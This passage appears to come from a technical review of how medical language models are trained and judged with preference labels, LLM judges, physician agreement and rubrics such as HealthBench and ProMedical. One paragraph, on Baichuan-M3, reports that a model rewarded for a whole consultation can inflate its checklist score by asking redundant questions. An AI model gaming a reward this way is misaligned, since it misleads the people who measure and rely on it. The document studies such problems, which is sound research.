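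GPT-4 also could not judge how useful a question was, because direct ranking left out the later turns in which the question would have helped. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that human annotators have the same problem. Annotators may prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a guess about what the user meant. The researchers simulated the user's response and the model's next answer, then labelled the original reply by whether the user ended up with the right information. On ambiguous factual questions, three models scored 4 to 5 points higher when trained on these labels than when trained on ordinary ones.

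So the fault may lie partly in what the annotator sees, and physicians who judged the same isolated replies might have rewarded advice too. An ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter) supports this. Dou and colleagues trained Baichuan2 on flowchart labels with and without the weights, and with one, two or three turns taken into account:

| Rule weights | Turns scored | Symptoms | Tests | Diagnosis |
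|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 5.1 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Equal | 2 | 9.5 | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Equal | 3 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 42.6 |
| By order of steps | 1 | 18.9 | 28.0 | 47.7 |
| By order of steps | 2 | 21.6 | 32.0 | 49.5 |
| By order of steps | 3 | 24.1 | 41.1 | 56.7 |

With equal weights and a single turn, the flowchart rules did no better than GPT-4's unguided choice, which scored 6.6, 42.2 and 44.2, so giving GPT-4 a list of things doctors value was not enough to improve the scores. Weighting the rules by the order of the steps more than tripled the symptom score, and so did looking two turns ahead. But looking ahead with equal weights barely changed the diagnosis score, so asking more questions did not by itself improve diagnoses. Each row is a single training run on the same 72 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

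The flowchart result may also have depended more on human annotators than the later paper implies. The earlier version used a small scoring model trained on 1,800 examples that ChatGPT had scored and human annotators had then corrected. The later version describes GPT-4 as the scorer but reports exactly the same results on the simulated patients, so Dou and colleagues probably carried the figures over. They do say that the two scorers performed comparably on 600 test examples. In the earlier version, the trained scorer matched the annotators' score exactly only 62.1% of the time, and ChatGPT only 56.2%.

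### What the rewritten replies contributed

The agent method scored highest, but it changed the replies as well as the labels. The ranker decided about 1,400 of the 4,000 pairs. Each of the other 2,600 or so produced up to three new pairs, two of which contained a reply written by GPT-4. If the researchers used them all, the model trained on about 9,200 pairs, more than half of which included a reply that neither of the other methods had. Direct ranking left only about 3,650 pairs.

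Planning the consultation didn't noticeably weaken GPT-4's overall preference for ChatGPT's replies over the doctors'. Leaving out ties, the ranker itself picked ChatGPT's reply 63% of the time, compared with 65% under direct ranking, though it may have done so in different pairs.

Another ablation points to the rewritten replies as the source of the extra questions:

| Training pairs | Symptoms | Distance from doctors' answers to single questions (lower is better) | DPO loss |
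|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 6.6 | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| Rewritten replies | 54.5 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Rewritten replies and direct ranking | 32.1 | 1.24 | 0.33 |

Training on the rewritten replies alone made the model more inclined to ask questions. This raised the symptom score to 54.5, far above any other result for Baichuan2, but made the model worse at answering a simple question. Adding GPT-4's direct rankings of the old replies shifted the model back towards giving advice. This restored its ability to answer simple questions but cut the symptom score to 32.1, which is the agent method's published result.

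A loss of 0.61, down from 0.69 at the start, corresponds to a probability of about 54% for the winning reply, and a loss of 0.19 to about 83%. These figures suggest that the model could very easily distinguish the rewritten replies from the others, and Dou and colleagues think it overfitted to the rewritten replies' style.

Like DistillDirect, the agent method assumes that the stronger model's text is better. GPT-4 wrote the winning reply, and nobody checked that it was an improvement. The researchers trained neither of the two models needed to measure what the planner's labels add: one trained on the ranker's 1,400 decisions alone, and another on direct ranking of a set that already included the rewritten replies.

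### The missing physicians

No physician labelled any of the 4,000 pairs for comparison, so the claim that GPT-4's preferences differ from physicians' rests on indirect evidence, chiefly that GPT-4 often chose ChatGPT's reply over a doctor's. But doctors may not prefer the kind of reply they write when they are busy. The physicians surveyed by Brooks and colleagues usually preferred GPT-4's answers to a forum physician's, and they might well have agreed with GPT-4 here too.

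The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that labels from GPT-4's unguided judgement of single replies produced a model that asked too few questions, at least for this test. That can be true even if Acikgoz and colleagues were right that GPT-4 agrees with doctors on single answers.

A few physicians could test this directly by labelling 200 of the pairs twice, first seeing only the two replies and then seeing the later turns as well. If their labels changed a lot, the main problem would be the format. If they favoured questions on the first reading, the original claim about GPT-4 would look much stronger.

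The simulated patients are not a neutral substitute for that check, because the labels and the test reward the same behavior. The flowchart favors doctors who seek information, and the test measures how much information they sought. Questions matter even more because the simulated patients are passive. *VeriSim* (2026) points out that simulated patients also tend to give accurate, coherent and complete histories as soon as they are asked, which real patients often don't.

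### From labelled pairs to simulated consultations

Dou later became a core contributor to the medical models of the Chinese company Baichuan. During training, *Baichuan-M2* (2025) talked to simulated patients, and a language model scored its replies against a rubric generated for each situation. Smaller simulators revealed details that nobody had asked for, contradicted the case file or ended the conversation too early, so the team added separate checks for each problem.

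Rewarding a model for asking questions can also lead it to ask too many. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) warns that a model scored on a whole consultation can raise its checklist coverage by asking redundant questions. Its remedy is to multiply the reward for an offending turn by a penalty factor, around 0.1 for repetition, without lowering the reward for the rest of the conversation. The 2024 test had no such penalty, only a limit of five rounds.

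On a new test with 303 cases and about 29 checklist items per case, *Baichuan-M3* scored 74.9 for its questioning, more than 20 points above experienced hospital physicians. The model may take a more thorough history than they do. Physicians evidently don't ask everything on the checklist, so a high score is not evidence of agreement with them.

Newer methods can score a question's usefulness without a preference label. *PCQC* (2026) uses the facts in a patient's file to answer several possible questions at the same point in a conversation, including ones the model never asked. A fixed scoring model then estimates how strongly each question and its answer support the correct diagnosis, and the model in training gets more credit for the more useful questions. This method requires cases with a known diagnosis.

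Direct labelling is still used, though. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a version of Google's medical dialogue system AMIE whose reward model was trained partly on Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices between pairs of replies.

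## AutoMOOVE and the disagreement among clinicians

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger check than the one two doctors did for Hippocrates. MeditronFO is a project at the Swiss university EPFL that builds medical models and publishes all of its data and code. The check uses reviews from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), an online platform open only to clinicians.

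Clinicians on MOOVE write short invented patient cases, often with a trap. They then read two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and say which they prefer or that the two are equal. They also rate the answers on criteria such as safety and clarity. The clinicians are all volunteers, but at $5 a review, the rate in the earlier illustration, the 3,482 reviews in this check would have cost about $17,400.

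### How AutoMOOVE picks a winner

AutoMOOVE is an LLM judge that automates the comparison. Its prompt describes the judge as an expert clinician, gives the case and both answers, and asks for a winner or a tie. The prompt for the overall verdict lists no criteria. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers add each possible verdict ("Model 1", "Model 2" or "Equal") to the prompt and read off how probable the judge finds each of its tokens.
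2. They take the verdict with the highest average log-probability.
3. They swap the two answers and repeat. If the judge's choice changes, they record a tie.
4. To compare models, they take the majority vote of three different judges, and record a tie if all three differ.

For a prompt $x$ and a verdict $v$ of $|v|$ tokens, the second step is

$$\hat v = \arg\max_{v}\; \frac{1}{|v|}\sum_{t=1}^{|v|} \log p(v_t \mid x, v_{<t})$$

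Averaging keeps a verdict from being rejected merely because it has more tokens. When the judge generated its verdict normally, its agreement with clinicians was almost the same.

Swapping the order of the answers makes a large difference. The main judge was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. When it compared one of the project's new models with MedGemma, Google's open medical model, the new model won 68.7% of the time if its answer came first and 50.9% if it came second. On 576 pairs that clinicians had reviewed, Gemma rated at most 16 as equal when given only one order, but the two-order rule produced 61 ties. So most of its ties are verdicts that changed with the order, whereas a clinician who chooses "equal" presumably thinks the answers are about equally good.

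### Agreement on all 1,325 pairs

Two or more clinicians reviewed each of 1,325 pairs, and 200 clinicians took part. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared each clinician's verdict with the most common verdict among the other clinicians who had reviewed the same pair, then compared Gemma's verdict with that same standard. If only one other clinician had reviewed the pair, that person's verdict was the standard. If the others were tied, the researchers skipped the comparison.

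| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician with another | – | 0.223 | 0.188 to 0.259 |
| One clinician with the plurality of the others | 58.0% | 0.309 | 0.267 to 0.350 |
| Gemma with the same plurality | 61.6% | 0.361 | 0.322 to 0.400 |

The two Hippocrates doctors had a kappa of 0.416, nearly twice the 0.223 among the MOOVE clinicians. But the MOOVE cases are meant to be difficult, and only the MOOVE clinicians could call a pair equal. Low agreement about preferences also occurs outside medicine. On a similar measure, Omar and colleagues found agreement of 0.28 in MultiPref, a general-purpose set of text preferences, and 0.12 in two sets about AI-generated images.

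Clinicians agree more with a plurality than with each other because a group's verdict depends less on any one person's quirks. Skipping ties also raises agreement, since it removes some of the most disputed pairs.

By this measure, Gemma stood in for the other clinicians at least as well as a typical clinician did. Its lead is small and the intervals overlap, so the lead may be due to chance. Gemma was ahead on pairs involving six of the eight main models, but behind on those involving Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only three pairs contained an answer from a MeditronFO model, so the check mainly covers other models, most of them older. Newer models may write answers that are harder to tell apart.

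A language model judge can agree with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other, even if its medical knowledge is no better than theirs. Its judgments only need to consistently reflect roughly the average clinician's preferences.

### Why unanimous pairs give a higher figure

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues give most prominence to the 576 pairs on which every reviewer gave the same overall verdict. Gemma agreed with the clinicians on 76.4% of these pairs, for a kappa of 0.583. Dropping the 81 pairs that either Gemma or the clinicians called ties raised kappa to 0.715. The three-judge vote had similar kappas, 0.564 with ties and 0.718 without.

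Clinicians are most likely to be unanimous when one answer is plainly better, and those pairs are easier for a judge too. Removing the 749 disputed pairs also raises the maximum possible agreement, because when two clinicians choose different answers, even a perfect judge can match at most half of their reviews.

Keeping only the unanimous pairs also removes more than half of the data, including the hardest choices. Unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only two clinicians reviewed 402 of the 576 pairs. With agreement as low as 0.223, the two clinicians must have agreed by chance on some of those pairs.

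Selecting the unanimous pairs is reasonable, because a split verdict is a poor standard for deciding whether a judge is right. UltraMedical also kept only the test pairs on which at least two experts agreed. The unanimous set is useful for testing whether a judge can identify an answer that clinicians clearly prefer. But a developer using the judge to label training data will give it all the pairs, so 0.361 is the more realistic figure for that purpose.

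### Agreement on safety

The clinicians also compared many of the answers on five separate criteria. The table covers only pairs from the unanimous set, where the clinicians had agreed on which answer was better overall.

| Criterion | Gemma with clinicians who agreed | Gemma with a single clinician | One clinician with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.606 | 0.478 | 0.509 |
| Safety | 0.311 | 0.204 | 0.306 |
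| Contextual fit | 0.597 | 0.486 | 0.615 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.604 | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.574 | 0.418 | 0.446 |

Safety has the lowest agreement in every column. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the judge's 0.311 as close to the clinicians' 0.306, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. The 0.311 covers 148 pairs, apparently those on which the clinicians had also agreed about safety, while the 0.306 includes their disagreements. It is fairer to compare the 0.306 with the 0.204 in the middle column, which is Gemma's agreement with a single clinician. By this measure, another clinician was a better substitute than the judge on safety and contextual fit, while the differences on the other three criteria are small.

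The low kappa for safety may be partly statistical, because kappa falls when one label dominates and the two answers in most pairs may be about equally safe. Safety produced the most ties when Gemma compared the MeditronFO models with their originals. Without the clinicians' raw agreement on safety, it is hard to say how much of the low kappa this explains.

### Six judges compared

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested five open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, as judges on the 576 unanimous pairs. For the results in the next table, each model was given every pair in both orders and wrote out its verdict. The last column leaves out pairs that either the model or the clinicians rated equal.

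| Judge | Kappa | "Equal" verdicts | Raw agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.587 | 63 | 85.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.560 | 70 | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.515 | 92 | 83.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.498 | 129 | 85.4% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.450 | 136 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.395 | 68 | 74.4% |

The open models differ mainly in how often they produce ties. When they pick a winner, they all match the clinicians about 85% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol produces few ties but disagrees with the clinicians on about a quarter of the remaining pairs.

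It isn't clear why. GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected medical errors that the clinicians missed, or it may have applied different criteria. All the judges ran with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance more than the others'. A developer can't assume that a more capable model will make choices closer to physicians'.

Judges with similar kappas can also reach opposite conclusions. The researchers compared their medical version of EuroLLM-9B, a small European model, with the original on 516 cases. The medical version's win rate was 34.2% with Qwen3.8 as the judge, 50.5% with Gemma and 70.7% with Muse-Glimmer. If a developer had used these verdicts as preference labels, the choice of judge would have determined whether training favoured the medical version's style or the original's.

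Answer length had only a small effect in the comparison with MedGemma. The correlation between the strength of a judge's preference and the relative length of the answers was 0.13 for Gemma and 0.14 for Qwen3.8. With Gemma as the judge, counting only answers of similar length lowered the new model's win rate from 58.8% to 56.9%. Length mattered more for the medical version of Apertus-8B, which typically wrote more than twice as much as the original model. Its win rate fell from 75.3% overall to 59.5% on answers of similar length, although there were only 42 such answers.

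### Errors that the judges missed

A separate audit in the same project tested whether language models could find mistakes in medical text. One clinician read 60 examples from an early version of the training data and rejected 10. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B then checked the same examples. Each found three of the six factual errors, two of the four unsafe recommendations and one of the four hallucinations (invented details).

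Gemini and Gemma did better at recognising that something was wrong. A screen that flagged any example with a negative score on at least one of the five MOOVE criteria caught nine of the ten rejected examples with Gemini and eight with Gemma. But it also flagged 17 and 11, respectively, of the 50 examples that the clinician had accepted.

These numbers are tiny, and the clinician may have made mistakes too. Still, the judge with the best agreement on preferences missed half of the factual errors, and a judge can't mark an answer down for an error it misses.

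### Physicians in MedSonor and MedArena

Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *MedSonor*, tested a medical model that listens to recordings such as coughs and heart sounds. Two attending physicians and four residents judged the same 18 comparisons. For each one, they heard a recording, read two anonymous answers and chose the better one or a tie. On average, two physicians agreed 59.6% of the time (95% interval, 46.0% to 73.8%). All six agreed on only four comparisons.

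The two attending physicians agreed 52.9% of the time, which works out at 9 of 17 comparisons, so in this small sample the more senior physicians did not agree more often. Yu and colleagues don't report kappa. It would be about 0.2 if the physicians almost never chose a tie and about 0.4 if they used all three labels equally often, which is in line with MOOVE.

Each physician earned 1,000 yuan for making 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half. That is roughly $90 an hour, but just over a dollar a comparison, because each took about 45 seconds. A hospital could buy labels at that price instead of the illustration's $5 if it accepted about 45 seconds of attention to each pair.

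MedArena is a public website where clinicians ask their own medical questions and vote between two models' answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians. The mean time per vote was 2.5 minutes but the median was only 55 seconds, so a few long deliberations account for much of the time. Because each clinician judged answers to a different question, the votes don't measure how often clinicians agree, and collecting more votes this way wouldn't change that.

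The voters' comments suggest why clinicians might disagree. Of the 153 preferences that came with a reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. One clinician liked an answer because it had more information, while another found an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief one. The reasons also varied with the task. Clarity and presentation made up 60% of the reasons given on questions about communicating with patients, while detail made up 75% of those given on clinical paperwork. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too many votes.

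### What disagreement means for a substitute

Low agreement among physicians has at least three possible causes, and each has different consequences for replacing them.

It may be noise. Perhaps one answer really is better, but physicians are tired or skim a long paragraph and sometimes miss it. Calderon and colleagues simulate this with a simple model in which an annotator gives the correct label with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise picks one at random, in proportion to how common each label is. The kappa between two annotators is then roughly

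$$\kappa_{ij} \approx (1-\eta_i)(1-\eta_j)$$

If all clinicians are equally noisy, a kappa of 0.223 between them means that $1-\eta$ is about 0.47. Even a judge that was never wrong would then have a kappa of only about 0.47 with a single clinician. If the disagreement is all noise, an excellent judge can have a low kappa, and asking more clinicians about each pair would reveal the right label.

The disagreement may instead be legitimate. Four clinicians who reviewed the prompts for MeditronFO's training data objected to an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment can be the right one where resources are scarce. A physician in a well-equipped hospital and one in a rural clinic could read the same two answers carefully and choose differently. More votes would show which view is more common, but wouldn't make the other one wrong. Any single judge will tend to favour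 one set of priorities, and a developer has to decide whether those priorities are right for the patients who will use the model. Keeping the split, for instance as a soft label of 0.67 when two of three physicians prefer A, at least records the disagreement.

Clinicians may also disagree because the question "Which answer is better?" leaves open what should count most. The remedy then is a narrower question. OpenAI's HealthBench goes further and uses criteria written by physicians.

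Showing physicians some of the same pairs again a few weeks later can separate these causes. If they often contradict their earlier choices, much of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their choices but still differ from each other, the cause is more likely to be different priorities or a vague question, and asking about one criterion at a time would help distinguish those two.

### The alternative annotator test

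Even if the cause remains unknown, a developer has to decide whether to use the judge. The alternative annotator test, which GPT-4 would have passed on the Hippocrates counts, gives a yes-or-no answer. In full, it works like this:

1. At least three physicians and the judge label the same pairs.
2. The researcher leaves out one physician, $j$. On each pair, the judge's score is the share of the remaining physicians who gave the same label as the judge. Physician $j$ gets a score in the same way.
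3. The researcher calculates $\rho_j^f$, the share of pairs on which the judge scores at least as high as physician $j$, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which physician $j$ scores at least as high as the judge. Equal scores count towards both.
4. A t-test checks whether the judge falls short of the physician by less than a margin $\varepsilon$.
5. The researcher repeats this for every physician and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the physicians.

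The statistic in the fourth step is

$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the difference across pairs. The judge succeeds if $t_j$ is far enough below zero.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as a physician on 75 of 100 pairs, and the physician does at least as well as the judge on 80. The two score equally on 55 pairs, the physician scores higher on 25 and the judge scores higher on 20. The physician is 5 percentage points ahead, with a standard error of about 6.7 points. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, $t$ is about −2.2 and the p-value is 0.014. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the p-value is 0.23 and the judge fails.

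The correction makes a p-value harder to interpret alone. With three physicians, all three tests succeed if every p-value is below about 0.027. If two of the tests clearly fail, the third needs a p-value below about 0.009.

The margin allows a cheaper annotator to pass even if it is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for replacing experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing lower-paid annotators saves less money. The choice of margin can decide the outcome. In their experiments, almost every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and almost none passed with one below 0.05.

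Because physicians are expensive, the suggested values give the judge the largest margin in medicine, even though its mistakes there may be the most harmful. Three recommendations from Calderon and colleagues apply to MOOVE: researchers should also consider the harm from mistakes, use a margin of 0.1 or less when human agreement is low, and perhaps require the judge to succeed against more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high.

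#### What data the test would need

The test needs about 50 to 100 pairs, with at least 30 from each annotator. MOOVE has 3,482 reviews, an average of about 17 per clinician, and many pairs have only two reviews. MedSonor's six physicians shared only 18 comparisons. Each had time for 120, so sharing 50 of them would have been enough.

Omar and colleagues' version suits MOOVE better because it lets different clinicians label different pairs. It requires three labels per pair, which at least 174 MOOVE pairs already have, not counting the disputed ones.

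Low agreement makes this version less demanding, though. Its default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. With agreement of 0.223, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.223), or about 0.08, so a panel's agreement could fall to 0.145 when the judge replaces one of three clinicians. Since the judge is involved in two of the three pairings on the panel, it could pass with agreement of only about 0.11 with each clinician, half of what the clinicians have with each other. (This ignores sampling error, and treats kappa as equivalent to the similar measure that the test uses.)

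Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answers at random starts to pass once agreement falls below 0.1. Agreement in MOOVE is barely above 0.2, and its interval extends below that minimum.

A better design would have three or more clinicians label the same 100 MOOVE pairs, including disputed cases, and run the test separately for each criterion. Calderon and colleagues also describe a variant that gives more weight to minority votes. That could suit safety, where the only clinician who notices a dangerous dose may be right.

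## Asking physicians for criteria instead of labels

A preference label doesn't include the physician's reason, so it is little help in judging the next pair of answers. If the physician instead writes a list of what a good answer to the question should contain, called a rubric, a language model can check any number of later answers against it.

Peking University produced preference labels in this way, but it used the same six flowchart rules for every consultation. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has separate criteria for each conversation.

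### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model wrote most of the conversations from lists that physicians drew up. OpenAI filtered the conversations for realism, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

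Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against viruses, and loses 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It takes one criterion at a time and decides only whether the answer meets it. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, the score is

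$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}\right)$$

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, illustrate this with an answer from their own company's medical assistant. A clinician tells the assistant that a patient with haemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot properly, has a large joint bleed. The patient has received clotting factor, but the bleeding continues and the blood pressure is falling. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor.

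| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says in the first sentence or two to call for help | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to send the user for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to raise blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which the formula raises to 0. If the answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That sentence makes a 20-point difference because the rubric both rewards it and penalises its absence.

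Once physicians have written the criteria, they don't have to read each new model's answers. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for about 3,500 HealthBench questions. GPT-4.1 checked the Overviews against 41,180 of the physicians' criteria, and the Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. The project's coders had no clinical expertise.

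### The check of the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1's judgements of whether an answer met a criterion by having physicians make the same judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements, covering 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. Nearly every combination was judged by exactly two physicians.

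The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would look quite accurate. HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. If two graders both say "met" in $a$ cases, both say "not met" in $d$ and disagree in $m$, then

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+m} + \frac{2d}{2d+m}\right)$$

A grader that marks every criterion "met" would get a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. When both graders use "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$, so one can convert the published figures to approximate kappas.

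| Comparison | Macro-F1 | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, as OpenAI reported | 0.709 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, rerun by Agnoli and colleagues | 0.707 | 0.41 |
| One physician with another, in the rerun | 0.681 | 0.36 |

GPT-4.1 thus agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that it matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes. Among individual physicians, it ranked in the top half in six themes and never in the bottom third.

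The physicians' agreement with each other was disappointing, though, with a kappa of about 0.36. That is higher than the 0.22 among MOOVE's clinicians but slightly lower than the 0.42 between the two Hippocrates doctors, who chose the better of two whole answers. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but narrow questions evidently don't guarantee agreement.

The check also covered only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. The published agreement figures therefore don't cover criteria specific to one conversation, which made up about 85% of those Agnoli and colleagues used. GPT-4.1 may be better at judging these, since it is easier to decide whether an answer recommends a double dose of warfarin than whether it hedges appropriately.

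Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and that differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When only the medical evidence was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was.

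So a developer could reduce disagreement somewhat by writing clearer cases, but these categories explain only about 3% of its variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so much of the rest could be noise.

### Critiques and successors

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without tying them to medical evidence, so nobody can tell why one item is worth more than another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tries to fix this. Seven specialists wrote its criteria, and every criterion that makes a medical claim cites at least one source. Three more clinicians checked the evidence, and two others settled disputes.

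HealthBench Professional (2026), OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, tests the answers that models give to clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 tasks. *MDIA* gives the best published score as 0.590, for OpenAI's own ChatGPT for Clinicians, and warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for answer length. This matters because a long answer has more chances to mention whatever the rubric rewards.

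Another problem is that points are added together, so an answer can offset a dangerous mistake by meeting enough other criteria. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer can meet 10 and still contain the mistake. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, takes away 5 points for failing one of its safety criteria and only 1 for failing one on formatting. Passing the safety criterion earns 6 points, a difference of 11 on a scale that spans 150, so an answer that fails only that criterion would still score 93%.

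### ProMedical's safety veto

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, don't let other merits offset a safety violation. Their rubrics produce three numbers for each answer:

- $S_1$, proficiency, is the weighted share of the required content that the answer contains.
- $S_2$, excellence, counts bonuses for qualities such as empathy.
- $S_3$, safety, counts serious violations, such as harmful advice.

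The answer with fewer violations wins. Proficiency decides only if the violations are equal, and excellence only if proficiency is equal too.

Suppose one answer about the haemophilia patient calls for help, mentions fluids and gives the right dose, but also recommends aspirin for the pain. Aspirin makes bleeding worse. With an added criterion of −10 for aspirin, HealthBench's formula would give this answer 15 out of 25, or 0.60. An answer that only called for help would get 0.40 and lose, but it would win under ProMedical's rule.

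For reinforcement learning, Geng and colleagues combine the three numbers into one reward:

$$r = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 0,\ 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \geq 1+\beta$$

The clip keeps the first part between 0 and $1+\beta$, where $\beta$ allows bonuses above a perfect proficiency score of 1. Since one violation subtracts at least $1+\beta$, an unsafe answer can never score higher than a safe one.

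#### Who wrote and checked the criteria

The 50,000 preference examples came from 823,703 questions and instructions in nine public datasets. Geng and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept items of medium to high difficulty, which left 51,990. The models Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote answers.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics, following instructions from experts, although the paper calls them "physician-derived". In each cycle, medical professionals corrected a batch of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for Gemini's next attempt. Experts eventually passed 96.4% of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 applied them to the answers, and its labels matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

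The remaining safety errors are especially important because, with the veto, one false alarm can reverse a preference. The analysis of GPT-4.1's mistakes is confusing about how common false alarms are. According to its table, 64% of the mistakes were cases where GPT-4.1 flagged acceptable answers as violations, but the text describes GPT-4.1 as too lenient.

#### Results

Geng and colleagues trained a reward model that reads one criterion at a time along with the answers. They tested it on 795 new questions. Licensed physicians had checked the answers against the rubrics and agreed closely with each other (weighted kappa 0.88). More concrete criteria may partly explain why this agreement was higher than HealthBench's 0.36.

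| Judge | Proficiency | Safety | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical's reward model | 90.3% | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 49.7% | 65.6% | 64.3% |

The small reward model is no better than the large models on proficiency, so its advantage comes from safety. It benefited from training on data from the same pipeline that produced the test. The safety scores are based on only 230 pairs, but a 10-point lead over GPT-5 is unlikely to be chance. The reward model still missed about one violation in eight, and a veto that relies on its judgments can't stop those.

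According to the abstract, reinforcement learning with the reward model raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 22.3% and its safety by 21.7%. Those figures are the differences between the first and last rows of the table, and they seem to measure improvement in judging answers, not writing them. Geng and colleagues do report that the model they trained to write answers beat versions trained on other reward signals, both on HealthBench and on their own test.

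They also relabelled UltraMedical's preference pairs with their rubrics, which is a more direct test of criteria against plain labels. A Qwen3-8B model trained on UltraMedical's original labels scored 80.5 on that dataset's benchmark. Training on the new labels raised the score to 81.9, and training on each criterion separately raised it to 83.6. The gain is modest, and both sets of labels came from language models, so the experiment can't show how rubrics compare with physicians' own choices.

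### One clinician label for every 400 from a model

Physicians can also keep labelling pairs, but far fewer of them. In *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024) used clinicians' choices to pick instruction data for BioMed-VITAL, a model that answers questions about medical images. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, wrote two answers to each question. Clinicians chose the better one, accepted both or dropped the question.

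Some of their choices became examples in the prompt when GPT-4V generated the full dataset. The choices also helped train a small model for selecting which generated examples to keep. Most of that model's training labels came from GPT-4V, which scored examples from 0 to 10 using a list of faults written by clinicians, such as missing information.

There was only one clinician preference for every 400 from GPT-4V, so the clinicians' could easily have had no influence. Cui and colleagues gave each one a weight $w$ in the loss:

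$$\mathcal{L} = w\sum_{\text{clinician}} \ell_i + \sum_{\text{model}} \ell_j$$

With the weight $w$ set to 1, the selection model matched clinicians' preferences 61.6% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 66.7%, when $w$ was 400, which gives the two sources equal total weight. But it was only 63.6% at 300 and 62.9% at 500, so the peak may be partly due to chance. Cui and colleagues also chose the weight using the same clinician-labelled test set on which they reported accuracy.

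The finished models then answered 193 questions about images.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, an earlier model | 57.9 |
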